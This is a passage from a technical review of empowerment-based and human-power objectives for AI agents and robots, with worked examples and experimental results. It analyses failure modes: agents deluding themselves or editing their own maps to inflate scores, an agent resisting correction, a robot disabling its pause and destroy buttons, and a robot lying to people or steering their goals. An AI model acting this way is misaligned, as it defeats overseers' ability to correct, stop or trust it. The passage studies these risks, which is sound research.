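The pessimist avoids the hall even when trying it would risk little. Suppose the doors no longer lock, and the agent will pass the fork on 1,000 days. If it tries the hall once, it loses at most 1 bit, and it might gain 1 bit every day. But the worst total is 1,999 bits with a trial and 2,000 without, so the pessimist never tries. An agent that instead minimised its greatest possible regret would try the hall, because a trial loses at most 1 bit, while never trying could forgo 1,000.

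A designer who has a particular failure in mind can give it a probability in the agent's model instead of having the agent assume the worst. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small chance at every step that a robot stops working, so that it has less reason to make people depend on it. For example, a robot might offer people either a lift that only it can operate, which reaches eight floors, or stairs that reach four. If the robot fails with probability δ, and its failure leaves people who chose the lift stuck on one floor, the lift is worth 3(1 − δ) bits on average and the stairs 2, so the stairs are better when δ is above 1/3. A second version adds a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and from then on works to reduce people's power.

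### Irreversible choice under unknown probabilities

Economists distinguish *risk*, where a person knows the probabilities, from *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, where she does not. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn. Economists often represent this preference with the pessimistic rule, applied to a set of probabilities instead of a set of models.

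Ambiguity and risk can have opposite effects on an irreversible choice. The landowner could develop her land for a total of 6 or preserve it and learn whether it was worth 10 or 0 wild. If it turned out to be worth 0, she could still develop it for 4. If the probability of the high value is p, preserving is worth

$$10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$$

At p = 1/2, preserving is worth 7, so the owner preserves the land. If she knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and assumes the worst, preserving is worth 5.2, so she develops it. If the probabilities are instead known to be even but the values are further apart, at 14 and −4, the average is still 5, but preserving is worth ½ · 14 + ½ · 4 = 9. More risk makes her alternatives more valuable because she can avoid the bad outcome, while ambiguity makes them less valuable to a pessimist because they pay off only if the news is good. An owner who counted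 bits would preserve the land in all three cases.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example in which ambiguity makes an investor invest earlier. She can pay 145 for a project whose present value is 100. The value rises or falls by half in each of two periods, and a payoff one period later counts a fifth as much. If rises and falls are equally likely, she waits for two rises. After the first, the project is worth 150, so investing would gain her 5, but waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, where 80 is her gain if she invests after a second rise. If she thinks the chance of a rise may be either 1/2 or 1/4 and assumes it is 1/4, waiting is worth only 4, so she invests after the first rise. The ambiguity also lowers the opportunity's value to her at the start from 0.8 to 0.25.

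Ambiguity can also delay investment. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, show this for a firm that owns a patent and can build a factory now or after it learns what demand will be. The table applies their two-period example to a factory that costs 10. If the firm builds at once, the factory earns 4 in the first period. In the second period, it earns more in a boom than in a slump. There is no interest.

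| What the firm believes | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of 16 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 3 | Build |
| More risk: earnings of 19 or 1, equally likely | 4 | 4.5 | Wait |
| Ambiguity: 16 or 4, chance of a boom between 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Wait |

Risk and ambiguity both lead the firm to wait, but risk raises the patent's value from 4 to 4.5, while ambiguity lowers it to 1.8.

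Miao and Wang explain why the two examples differ. Their investor receives a known value as soon as she invests, so only the value of waiting is ambiguous. A factory's earnings stay ambiguous after the firm builds it, and this can reduce the value of building more than it reduces the value of waiting. Similarly, a firm that is considering closing does so earlier if it is unsure of its prospects in business, and later if it is unsure what it would get elsewhere. Under complete ignorance, waiting has no value, so an investor who would receive a known value invests as soon as the project is worth more than it costs.

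Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack found that executives held their options longer when the share price was more volatile and tended to exercise them earlier when estimated ambiguity was higher. An executive who exercises an option learns at once what the shares are worth, so this choice fits the case of a known payoff. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the researchers could estimate ambiguity from market data.

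Pessimism therefore doesn't reliably keep options open. It favours whichever course the agent understands best, and that may be the irreversible one.

### Exploring to improve the model

Exploration can correct the model, which soft maximisation and pessimism leave unchanged. But empowerment alone gives an agent little reason to explore, since a place where it has tried nothing can score 0 bits. Suppose an agent has a familiar switch, worth 1 bit, and a panel of eight untried buttons that each light a different lamp. The panel would be worth 3 bits to an agent that knew this, but this agent doesn't, so it stays with the switch. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) contrasts empowerment, which leads an agent to regions it can control, with other rewards, which lead it to observations that improve its model.

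Some of these other rewards have the opposite fault. Information gain, for example, kept an agent watching randomly moving walls. Adding empowerment to information gain helped in the experiments by Mantiuk and colleagues, because the sum is highest where the agent has control but still has something to learn.

An earlier proposal, *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck and colleagues, 2021), builds exploration into empowerment itself by rewarding an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. On the panel, each press improves the estimate until it reaches 3 bits. With a lamp that flickers at random, the estimate soon settles near zero, so the agent earns no further reward by staying. In simple grid worlds, the agent still tried to explore the whole space, but it concentrated on places where it seemed to have more influence and avoided noise and traps. The agent must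 be rewarded for making the estimate more accurate, not higher, because otherwise it would gain by overrating its control.

### Collecting data on the effects of actions

A world model can also be wrong because its training data contain too little variety. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, studied models that predict video of what a robot will see after a given action. When the training data came from experts, the models tended to predict success regardless of the action. Experts nearly always do the right thing, so a model can fit their data without learning what any other action would do. An agent that used such a model to count its options would predict the same future for every action and score its freedom of choice at 0 bits.

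The researchers measure how much a model has learned about actions by how much its predictions improve when it is given the action. They prove that this improvement can't exceed the mutual information between actions and next states in ideal data from the same states and choices of action. Choosing actions to maximise that information is the same problem as finding one-step empowerment, but here the agent uses the solution to decide what data to collect, not the maximum to score states.

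Their method, AIM, rewards each recorded step with two terms:

$$\log\frac{q(a|s,s')}{\beta(a|s)} + \log\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)}$$

In the first term, β(a|s) is how often the existing data contain action a in state s (not the β of soft maximisation), and q(a|s,s') is how well one can infer the action from its result. If 99 of every 100 presses of a light switch in the data are upward, the term is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for pressing it down and seeing the lamp go out. It is about 0.01 bits for pressing it up. If the lamp flickers at random, the term is zero, because the result doesn't help to identify the action. The second term rewards visits to states that are rarer in the data, d(s), than in the situations where the model will be needed, ρ(s).

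The main test was a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The researchers added 500 episodes collected with AIM to 3,000 expert episodes. A model trained on this data predicted the position of the robot's tip as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as much data. In a harder test, they scored predictions of both the tip and the block over 33 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. On runs by a weak imitator of the experts, AIM raised the score from 0.20 to 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the model trained on 300,000 episodes. On runs that pushed the block away from its target, the model trained on 300,000 episodes scored higher, with 0.20 against 0.17.

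Adding 500 episodes from a standard curiosity method slightly lowered the first score, to 0.19, so the way of collecting data clearly mattered. It is less clear that measuring the influence of actions was the reason, because removing either the first or the second term of the reward still gave a score of 0.34. In a smaller grid world, random actions from random starting points worked best. All the tests were simulations, where a harmful action does no real damage.

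### Discounting doubtful predictions

An agent that can't collect more data could at least rely less on predictions that have little experience behind them. Disagreement between several predictors is a poor guide to this, as Berger and colleagues found when it stayed low while the errors grew. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, instead train one model to report how much evidence supports each predicted step. If the evidence amounts to S, the *doubt* is

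$$u = \frac{2}{2+S}$$

The doubt is 1 when there is no evidence (S = 0) and falls to 0.1 when S = 18. A standard Dreamer model behaves as if S were 198 at every step, including steps unlike any it has seen. During training, a penalty pushes S toward zero wherever the data don't support a higher value.

Doubt about one step also affects everything predicted after it. Wen and colleagues therefore give each step with doubt u a *trust* of (1 − u)/0.99, capped at 1, and multiply the trust of successive steps. A doubt of 0.1 gives a trust of about 0.91, and ten such steps in a row reduce the trust to about 0.39. When the agent compares plans, it multiplies each predicted reward by the trust remaining at that point.

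To test whether doubt detects a changed world, the researchers opened a sealed room in a maze after training. Across four kinds of world model, doubt was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view 77 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The entropy of the prediction was higher for the new room 31 to 75 per cent of the time. Judged by entropy, the new room usually appeared more familiar than the rest of the maze to three of the four models, because its walls looked like those seen in training. In another test, doubt crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 falls, while entropy did not cross its threshold before any of them.

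Wen and colleagues also had an agent turn away and choose again whenever its doubt stayed high for three frames. In a maze with a repainted dead end, the agent turned back at step 24 and reached its goal at step 190. Without this rule, the same agent wandered in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. This was only one pair of runs, and the rule helped partly because the new paint was in a dead end. The walls had not moved, so the agent's knowledge of the layout was still correct, and the same rule could have turned it away from a repainted corridor that led to the goal. Across two altered maps, 143 of 145 such turns happened inside changed rooms, so the agent's doubt did respond to change.

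These tests used ordinary rewards, but a freedom-seeking agent could discount its future options in the same way. At the fork, if its trust in the hall were 0.5, it would value the hall at 1.5 bits and take the room. It would then share the pessimist's problem of avoiding what it doesn't know. An agent that explores uses the same doubt to decide where to go next. Which use is better depends largely on whether the agent can come back. It can try a doubtful door that stays unlocked, but it should look for other evidence before going through one that locks behind it. Suppose the hall is equally likely to have eight exits or two. Each branch is then worth 2 bits on average, but looking through a window first would let the agent choose the better one, raising the average to ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5 bits.

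### Agents that can influence their own models

So far the agent has wanted an accurate model. But the agent's score depends on what it observes and believes, so it may be able to raise the score without gaining any freedom.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and its environment that lets the agent choose what it will observe. They considered four idealised agents. The first maximises a reward signal, so it sets the box to show the highest reward. The second pursues a goal defined by its observations and makes the goal appear to be met. The third wants to predict its observations and makes them easy to predict. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, has no use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has chosen itself.

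An agent that maximises empowerment would be strongly attracted to the box, because empowerment measures control over observations. If the box can show 256 different pictures, it offers 8 bits, far more than the room or the hall. The agent is right that it controls what it sees. The problem is that empowerment measures freedom by observations, while the designer cared about places.

Bill Hibbard replied in 2012 with *model-based utility functions*. His agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, then assigns value to the states of that model instead of to its observations. If the model includes the box, the agent knows that a new picture doesn't add an exit to the hall. This solves only part of the problem for a freedom-seeking agent, because the 256 settings of the box are also states of the world. The designer still has to specify which parts of the model count, as in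 the experiments with the ant and the ball. The method also depends on the model being roughly right, and an agent that had used the box from the beginning might never learn what was outside it.

An agent might also be able to change its model directly, for example by editing a stored map. Suppose its map correctly shows two exits from the hall, and it could draw six more that don't exist. If it scores the edit by the map it will have afterwards, the hall's score rises from 1 bit to 3, so it makes the edit. It gains nothing if it uses its present map, because drawing an exit doesn't create one. The decision rule should therefore score future states with the present model M, even if the agent will believe something else by then.

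The agent can't raise its score as easily by gathering ordinary evidence. If it thinks the hall is equally likely to have eight exits or two, its score for the hall averages 2 bits both before and after it tries the handles.

However, scoring by the present model can make an agent resist correction. Suppose its map shows eight exits from the hall, and an engineer wants to change this to two. If the agent accepts the change, it will take the room and get 2 bits. If it refuses, it will take the hall, which it values at 3 − 2r bits, where r is the probability it assigns to the engineer being right. It accepts only if r is above 1/2. An agent that is too sure of its model will therefore resist having its errors corrected, even though it isn't trying to deceive itself.

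A model can contain false options that the agent didn't put there. Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of possible goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so "wishful thinking". They are particularly concerned about the model of how people behave. If a robot assumes that people always find their way, it will count options they can't use and see no need to put up signs. Selection alone can cause such errors. If ten models fit the data equally well and a designer keeps the one that predicts the most freedom, that prediction is probably too high, for the same reason as in the optimiser's curse.

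Training the model only to predict accurately, and keeping the freedom score out of its training, is only a partial precaution because the agent's choices still determine what data the model gets. If the agent never tries the handles in the hall, the model can accurately predict everything the agent has seen and still include six exits that don't exist.

### Predictions that change what they predict

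Prediction is difficult even for an accurate model when the prediction itself changes the outcome. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. Suppose an app tells everyone in Anna and Ben's town the chance x that a driver will find a parking space. More people drive when the figure is higher, so the true chance is 0.9 − 0.8x. If the app announces 90 per cent, the true chance is 18 per cent. Only an announcement of 50 per cent turns out to be correct, and at that chance driving is worth 1.5 bits and Anna should cycle. If the app announced the true chance from the previous evening, its figures would run 90, 18, 76, 30 and so on, gradually settling at 50. If drivers reacted more strongly, the figures might never settle.

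In other cases, more than one prediction would come true if announced. Suppose a late ferry runs only if enough passengers turn up, and people turn up only if the app predicts that it will run. Either "it will run" or "it will not run" would be accurate if the app announced it, so training for accuracy doesn't favor one over the other, but only the first gives people the option of crossing the river.

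Heitzig and Potham expect that any world model used for decisions will sometimes have to make such predictions. They also point out that a robot's policy can change the rewards the robot receives, for example because people adapt to the policy. They suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy. The simplest is what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. For the parking spaces, the answer is 90 per cent, which is correct if nobody sees it but would badly mislead drivers if the app announced it. The agent therefore has to treat the announcement as an action and use its world model to predict what people will do after each possible announcement.

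## When the freedom belongs to other people

An agent can also value someone else's options. Suppose a robot wants to give Ben, the cyclist, as much freedom as possible for the evening. It could get him the keys to his friend's helicopter, but he can't fly it. A night bus stops in eight villages, but he doesn't know it runs. Even if the robot tells him, he may misread the timetable and end up in the wrong village. The robot's world model therefore has to cover Ben as well as the roads. It must predict what he can do, what he understands about his situation, and what he would do if he wanted to reach each place.

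The robot can count Ben's options without knowing where he wants to go. It can imagine him having each goal in turn and predict how he would pursue it, much as an agent counting its own options imagines taking each exit. If it is wrong about how Ben would act, it will miscount his options even if it knows every bus route.

### A measure of another person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built an objective for robots on this idea, and they revised it in 2026. A goal g is a set of states that a person h might want to bring about, such as all the states in which Ben is at the lake. The first step is to estimate how likely she is to attain each goal she might have:

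$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_h^g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If everything ends before she reaches the goal, C is 0. The discount factor γ_h is slightly below 1, so a goal she reaches later counts a little less. The average over next states s' depends on how she would act if she had this goal and on how other people and the robot act.

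The second step combines the goals into her individual power, in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can attain any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, as in the earlier measures. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a reliable option counts for more than several unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, including that a delay affecting all goals equally should not change which of two states gives her more power, and that her power in two unconnected situations should add up.

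Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes complete control and complete chance over the same number of outcomes equal and opposite in value, a symmetry they find natural. In the lobby with four doors, suppose a person's possible goals are the places where she could end up, and ignore discounting. The two sure exits give her 1 bit of power. The eight lifts each reach the intended floor with probability 9/16, so they give her log₂(8 × (9/16)²), or 1.34 bits. The water slide always ends in the same pool, so it gives her 0 bits. The trapdoor drops her into one of sixteen cellars at random, so she has a 1/16 chance of reaching the one she wants, which gives her log₂(16 × (1/16)²), or −4 bits. Complete control over which of the sixteen cellars she reached would give her 4 bits.

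They prefer this measure to empowerment because empowerment has no clear connection to whether people get what they want. Suppose a traveller can choose between two taxis. One takes her to village A or B, depending on a coin toss, and the other to C or D. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because her destination always reveals which taxi she took. But she can't count on reaching any particular village, and with ζ = 2 her power is 0 bits. Empowerment also assumes that she uses her actions as well as possible, whereas their measure depends on what the robot predicts she would actually do. If she always chose perfectly and ζ were 1, her power in a single choice would be at least as high as her empowerment.

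### Combining people, times and uncertain outcomes

The third step combines the power of everyone affected:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, it falls to 0.68 bits. The formula especially protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each and the robot takes away one person's bit, no gain for the other can make up for it.

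That protection weakens as more people benefit. A robot with ξ = 1 will take one person's last bit if doing so gives very many bits to each of two others who have 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham show that protecting the last bit against any gains to n others requires 2^ξ − 1 to be at least n, so for a thousand others ξ must be about 10.

The last steps combine power over time and over uncertain futures. If P_u is the combined power at time u, the robot's long-term score from time t is

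$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

γ_r sets how much weight the score gives to later times, η how much it penalises power that rises and falls, and ρ how much it penalises uncertainty. The robot chooses by soft maximisation of this score.

This makes the robot more cautious than one that maximises expected bits. In the earlier choice between a room with four exits and a hall with either eight exits or two, an agent that maximised expected bits chose the hall if the probability of eight exits was above 1/2. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, this robot leads a person to the hall only if that probability is above 2/3.

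### How many options a person can use

The robot's model of how people choose can change how many options it offers. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu of k items, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person usually picks the item she wants but sometimes picks another, with equal chances for all the wrong ones. If β measures how reliably she chooses, she gets what she wants with probability

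$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

Her power is log₂(k C^ζ). Each extra item adds a goal she could attain, but it also makes her more likely to pick the wrong item. Her power is greatest when

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

A robot that maximised her empowerment would keep adding items, because log₂ k always rises with k.

Suppose ζ = 2 and her true β is 2. The best menu then has about 6 items, and she gets the item she wants 60 per cent of the time. The table shows the menus that robots with different beliefs about her would offer.

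| β the robot assumes | Items it offers | Bits it expects her to have | Bits she really has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.40 | 0.69 |

The robot that assumes β = 3 expects 19 items to give her more power than six (2.40 bits against 1.94). They actually give her less, because with 19 she gets what she wants only 29 per cent of the time. The robot's model of the menu is correct, and its only mistake is about her. It may have trouble discovering this mistake, because if she orders soup when she wanted fish, a robot that doesn't know her goals sees only that she ordered soup.

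The formula describes a single choice from an unsorted list, so it doesn't imply that people should always be offered six options. If 36 items are sorted into six groups of six, and she finds the right group as reliably as she finds the right item within it, she has about 2.19 bits, twice the 1.09 bits she gets from one choice among six. The same 36 items in one list give her only 0.13 bits.

### Confirmations and promises

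A robot that wants people to attain their goals has a reason to check their commands before acting if people make mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and each command she gives has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The robot decides how many matching commands it needs before it acts. If the commands don't match, she starts again. Each command takes one step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot values only her power at the start. The results for ζ = 2 are as follows.

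| Commands needed | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing | Discounted chance that she gets what she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |

The robot therefore asks her to confirm once, so she gives two commands in all. If the discount factor were 0.9, waiting would be worse for her than mistakes, and the robot would obey her first command immediately.

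The best number of commands can fall as the rate of mistakes rises. It is three at 40 per cent but one at 50 per cent, because confirmations that are no better than coin tosses only waste time. Overestimating her mistakes is also safer than underestimating them. She loses 0.03 bits to an unnecessary question if she never makes mistakes, but 0.23 bits if the robot wrongly assumes that she never does and obeys at once.

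People also need to know how the robot will respond to them. Suppose it has two unlabelled buttons, one for coffee and one for tea. The robot knows which is which, so it could calculate that a person has 1 bit of empowerment. But she has to guess, so she gets the drink she wants half the time and has −1 bit of power. Labels raise this to 1 bit, provided the robot keeps its promise about what each button does. If there were only a few buttons for many possible goals, the robot would try to make each button serve a different group of goals.

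The 2025 version models people's behavior in more detail. People sometimes follow habits, and otherwise they are more likely to choose actions that look better to them. They base their expectations of one another partly on social norms, which gives the robot a reason to follow norms that help people coordinate. The model also assumes that people expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic.

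### Pause and destroy buttons

The same objective can give the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off. Heitzig and Potham give their robot a pause button, which a person can press again to restart it, and a button that destroys it permanently. The robot can disable either one. A working button gives the person another choice, worth 1 bit, but she loses the robot's help whenever she stops it.

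They calculate that a robot that thinks its help is worth d bits keeps the pause button working if it expects her to pause it less than about 1/d of the time. In a simulation where the help was worth 10 bits, the limit was about 1/11. The robot usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would end the robot's help for ever. Their approximation implies that a robot that expects her to pause it 5 per cent of the time leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of her using it is below about one in a thousand per step.

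However, the proof uses the number of bits itself where the objective has 2 to the power of minus that number, so the objective penalizes large losses of power much more heavily than the proof does. If one repeats the calculation with the objective as defined and ξ = η = 1, a robot whose help is worth 2 bits allows pausing if it expects to be paused less than about a third of the time. If its help is worth 10 bits, the limit is about one in a thousand instead of one in eleven. The general conclusion still holds, but a very useful robot would tolerate far less pausing than the published figures suggest.

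All of these quantities come from the robot's own model. If the robot overestimates how much it helps, it may disable the pause button when people have good reason to use it. It is also less willing to let people pause it the more often it expects them to want to.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might do other things people may not welcome. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example if it does research and only it can understand some of the results. It might withhold something useful from a person because it expects her to harm herself with it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power by the objective's measure. But the robot acts on its estimate of that power, so this defence holds only if both the measure and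 the world model are right.

### Helpers that don't know the goal

Earlier experiments tested whether a helper can be useful without knowing what someone wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared a helper that maximised a simulated person's empowerment with one that inferred her goal from her movements. In the harder test, four blocks trapped the person in the centre of a grid, and only the helper could move them. The table gives results from 100 trials with each helper. The steps are averages over the trials in which she reached her goal.

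| Helper | Success | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every cell a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

A helper that inferred the person's goal failed when it put a block on the place she wanted to reach. She then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence about her goal, so neither moved again. The empowerment helper did not infer a goal, so it could not get the goal wrong, but it needed more steps. Inferring the goal is therefore better if the helper has a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since a helper that switched to empowerment in these deadlocks would move the block away.

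They also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a program that could override their controls. One version of the program was rewarded only for successful landings. The other also received a small bonus for states from which random actions led to widely spread positions, as a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. The program did not know where the landing site was, and the bonus taught it to steady the craft. When the bonus was too large, the program tended to hover and prevent landing, presumably because a craft on the ground can't reach other positions.

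A helper with a short horizon can also get in the way of the agent it is meant to help. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, would reach. In one grid, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. The helper did this when its horizon was long enough and it gave enough weight to later steps. In another grid, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could enter without help. A helper with a short horizon that gave weight to later steps blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few choices inside. A helper with a longer horizon stayed out of the way.

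In two larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how much choice the leader had by how unpredictable its next action was. In a game where two agents had to gather apples together, a helper trained with this measure did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. But the measure depends on what the leader tends to do, so, like Rehn's, it falls when one option is clearly best.

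In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) used a cooking game with image observations, where a helper and a simulated person had to pass ingredients around a kitchen. The helper maximised the person's effective empowerment, given how she currently acts. It learned to estimate this by comparing predictions of later states that used her action with predictions that did not. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a helper that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred her reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. The last two were weak competitors because they did worse than random help, but the new method also beat random help in all three kitchens.

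Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the person's average reward across possible goals. The proof assumes that every state can be reached and that her goals are spread evenly over the possible states, so it guarantees nothing for a person who wants one particular thing.

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated person out of part of the space. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions, but with only one person in the grid, the experiment didn't test fairness between people.

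### A coding assistant that stops early

The most practical test so far concerns programmers. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reasoned that typing what a language model can predict gives a programmer little control over the finished program, so an assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make. They trained an assistant on existing programs, choosing at each point the longest continuation that a language model gave a probability above a threshold. In the study with people, the threshold was 1 in 16 for the whole continuation.

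Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it (9.56 per suggestion, compared with 12.91).

The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long, so some people may have liked being interrupted less. But in tests with simulated programmers, the trained assistants led to more correct programs than untrained assistants with equally strict length limits, so short suggestions alone don't explain the benefit. The training method also relies on unpredictability, which is only an upper limit on control. Random typing, for example, is hard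 to predict but gives nobody control over a program. All the tasks were competition problems, where the choices may differ from those in ordinary programming.

### When freedoms conflict

In most of these experiments, the helper had only one person to help. In shared spaces, giving one person more freedom can leave another with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small grids in which an assistant moved boxes for a user. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment under the trained assistant with its level when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the bystander had less under the trained assistant.

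| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant could harm the bystander without having a reason to. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it didn't help the user.

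The last row shows how the assistant's model of one person can affect another. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's options, so it had less reason to stop those movements. The 27 per cent figure may also be low partly because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random. That assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander too, which makes it easier for the trained assistant to look harmless.

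The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Including everyone in the objective therefore doesn't remove the conflict, and someone still has to decide how much each person's freedom should count.

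Heitzig and Potham's formula for P is one way to decide. A robot that follows it divides resources equally if each unit adds no more bits than the last. But suppose two neighbours have the parts for one boat. A whole boat gives its owner 3 bits, and half a boat gives nobody any. The robot gives all the parts to one neighbour, because this raises their combined power from −1 to about −0.17 bits. Letting the neighbours share the boat would be better, but the robot can choose this only if its world model includes sharing.

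If the number of people can change, the formula would give the robot a reason to discourage births. Two parents with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2 bits. If they have a child who also has 3 bits, and they lose none of their own, the total falls to 1.42 bits, because each person adds to a sum and P falls as that sum grows. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed set of people and acknowledge that population ethics could cause problems in large applications.

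### Particular options

The example of having a child also raises an objection that applies however one adds up people's power. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, yet nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children. People often give up many options for one that matters more to them. The helper that blocked the dead end and the program that hovered over the landing site both failed for this reason.

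Heitzig and Potham's measure partly answers the objection, because having a child can itself be one of the goals it counts. If the robot always prevented the couple from having a child, their chance of attaining that goal would be zero, and their power would be lower from the start. The robot in the confirmation example eventually obeys for the same reason. But once the couple have the child, they have fewer options, so the robot may still have a reason to delay them.

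A stronger reply is to give more weight to goals that a person is likely to have. Suppose a helper can open only one of two doors for a woman, one leading to four rooms and the other to her desk. If all five places count equally, the helper opens the door to the four rooms. If it weights each place by the probability that she wants to go there, it opens the door to her desk if the probability for her desk is above one half. Heitzig and Potham suggest learning such weights, which would allow a gradual transition between a helper that ignores a person's goals and one that pursues them.

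The drawback is that the helper can again be wrong about the goal, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. It may also gain a reason to influence what people want. A helper that counts all possible goals equally gains nothing by changing a person's wishes, but one that scores her future by the goals she will have then can raise the score by steering her toward goals that are easy to attain.

### Felt freedom and false beliefs

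How free people feel is also a poor substitute for measuring what they can do, because they can be wrong about it. A robot that tried to make people feel free could succeed without giving them any options. For example, it could hide that a door is locked, as long as nobody tries the handle. In Du and colleagues' study, people landed about twice as often with the better program. They also rated their control somewhat higher, 4.7 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

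Calculating C from the robot's world model avoids the trick with the locked door, because believing a locked door is open doesn't help anyone walk through it. But C also depends on how people act, and they act on their beliefs. Suppose ten households share a well that runs dry if they all take as much as they like. A robot could tell each household that the others will cut off anyone who takes too much. This is false, but if everyone believes it, the well keeps its water and each household can do more with its day, so the robot's lie has really increased their power.

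Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot's model predicts. The robot would then have a reason to share its predictions instead of exploiting people's mistakes. The designer also has to choose how much weight to give the penalty, since the honest robot may have to accept a dry well. If the robot's model of the households is wrong, the penalty gives it a reason to spread its mistake to them.
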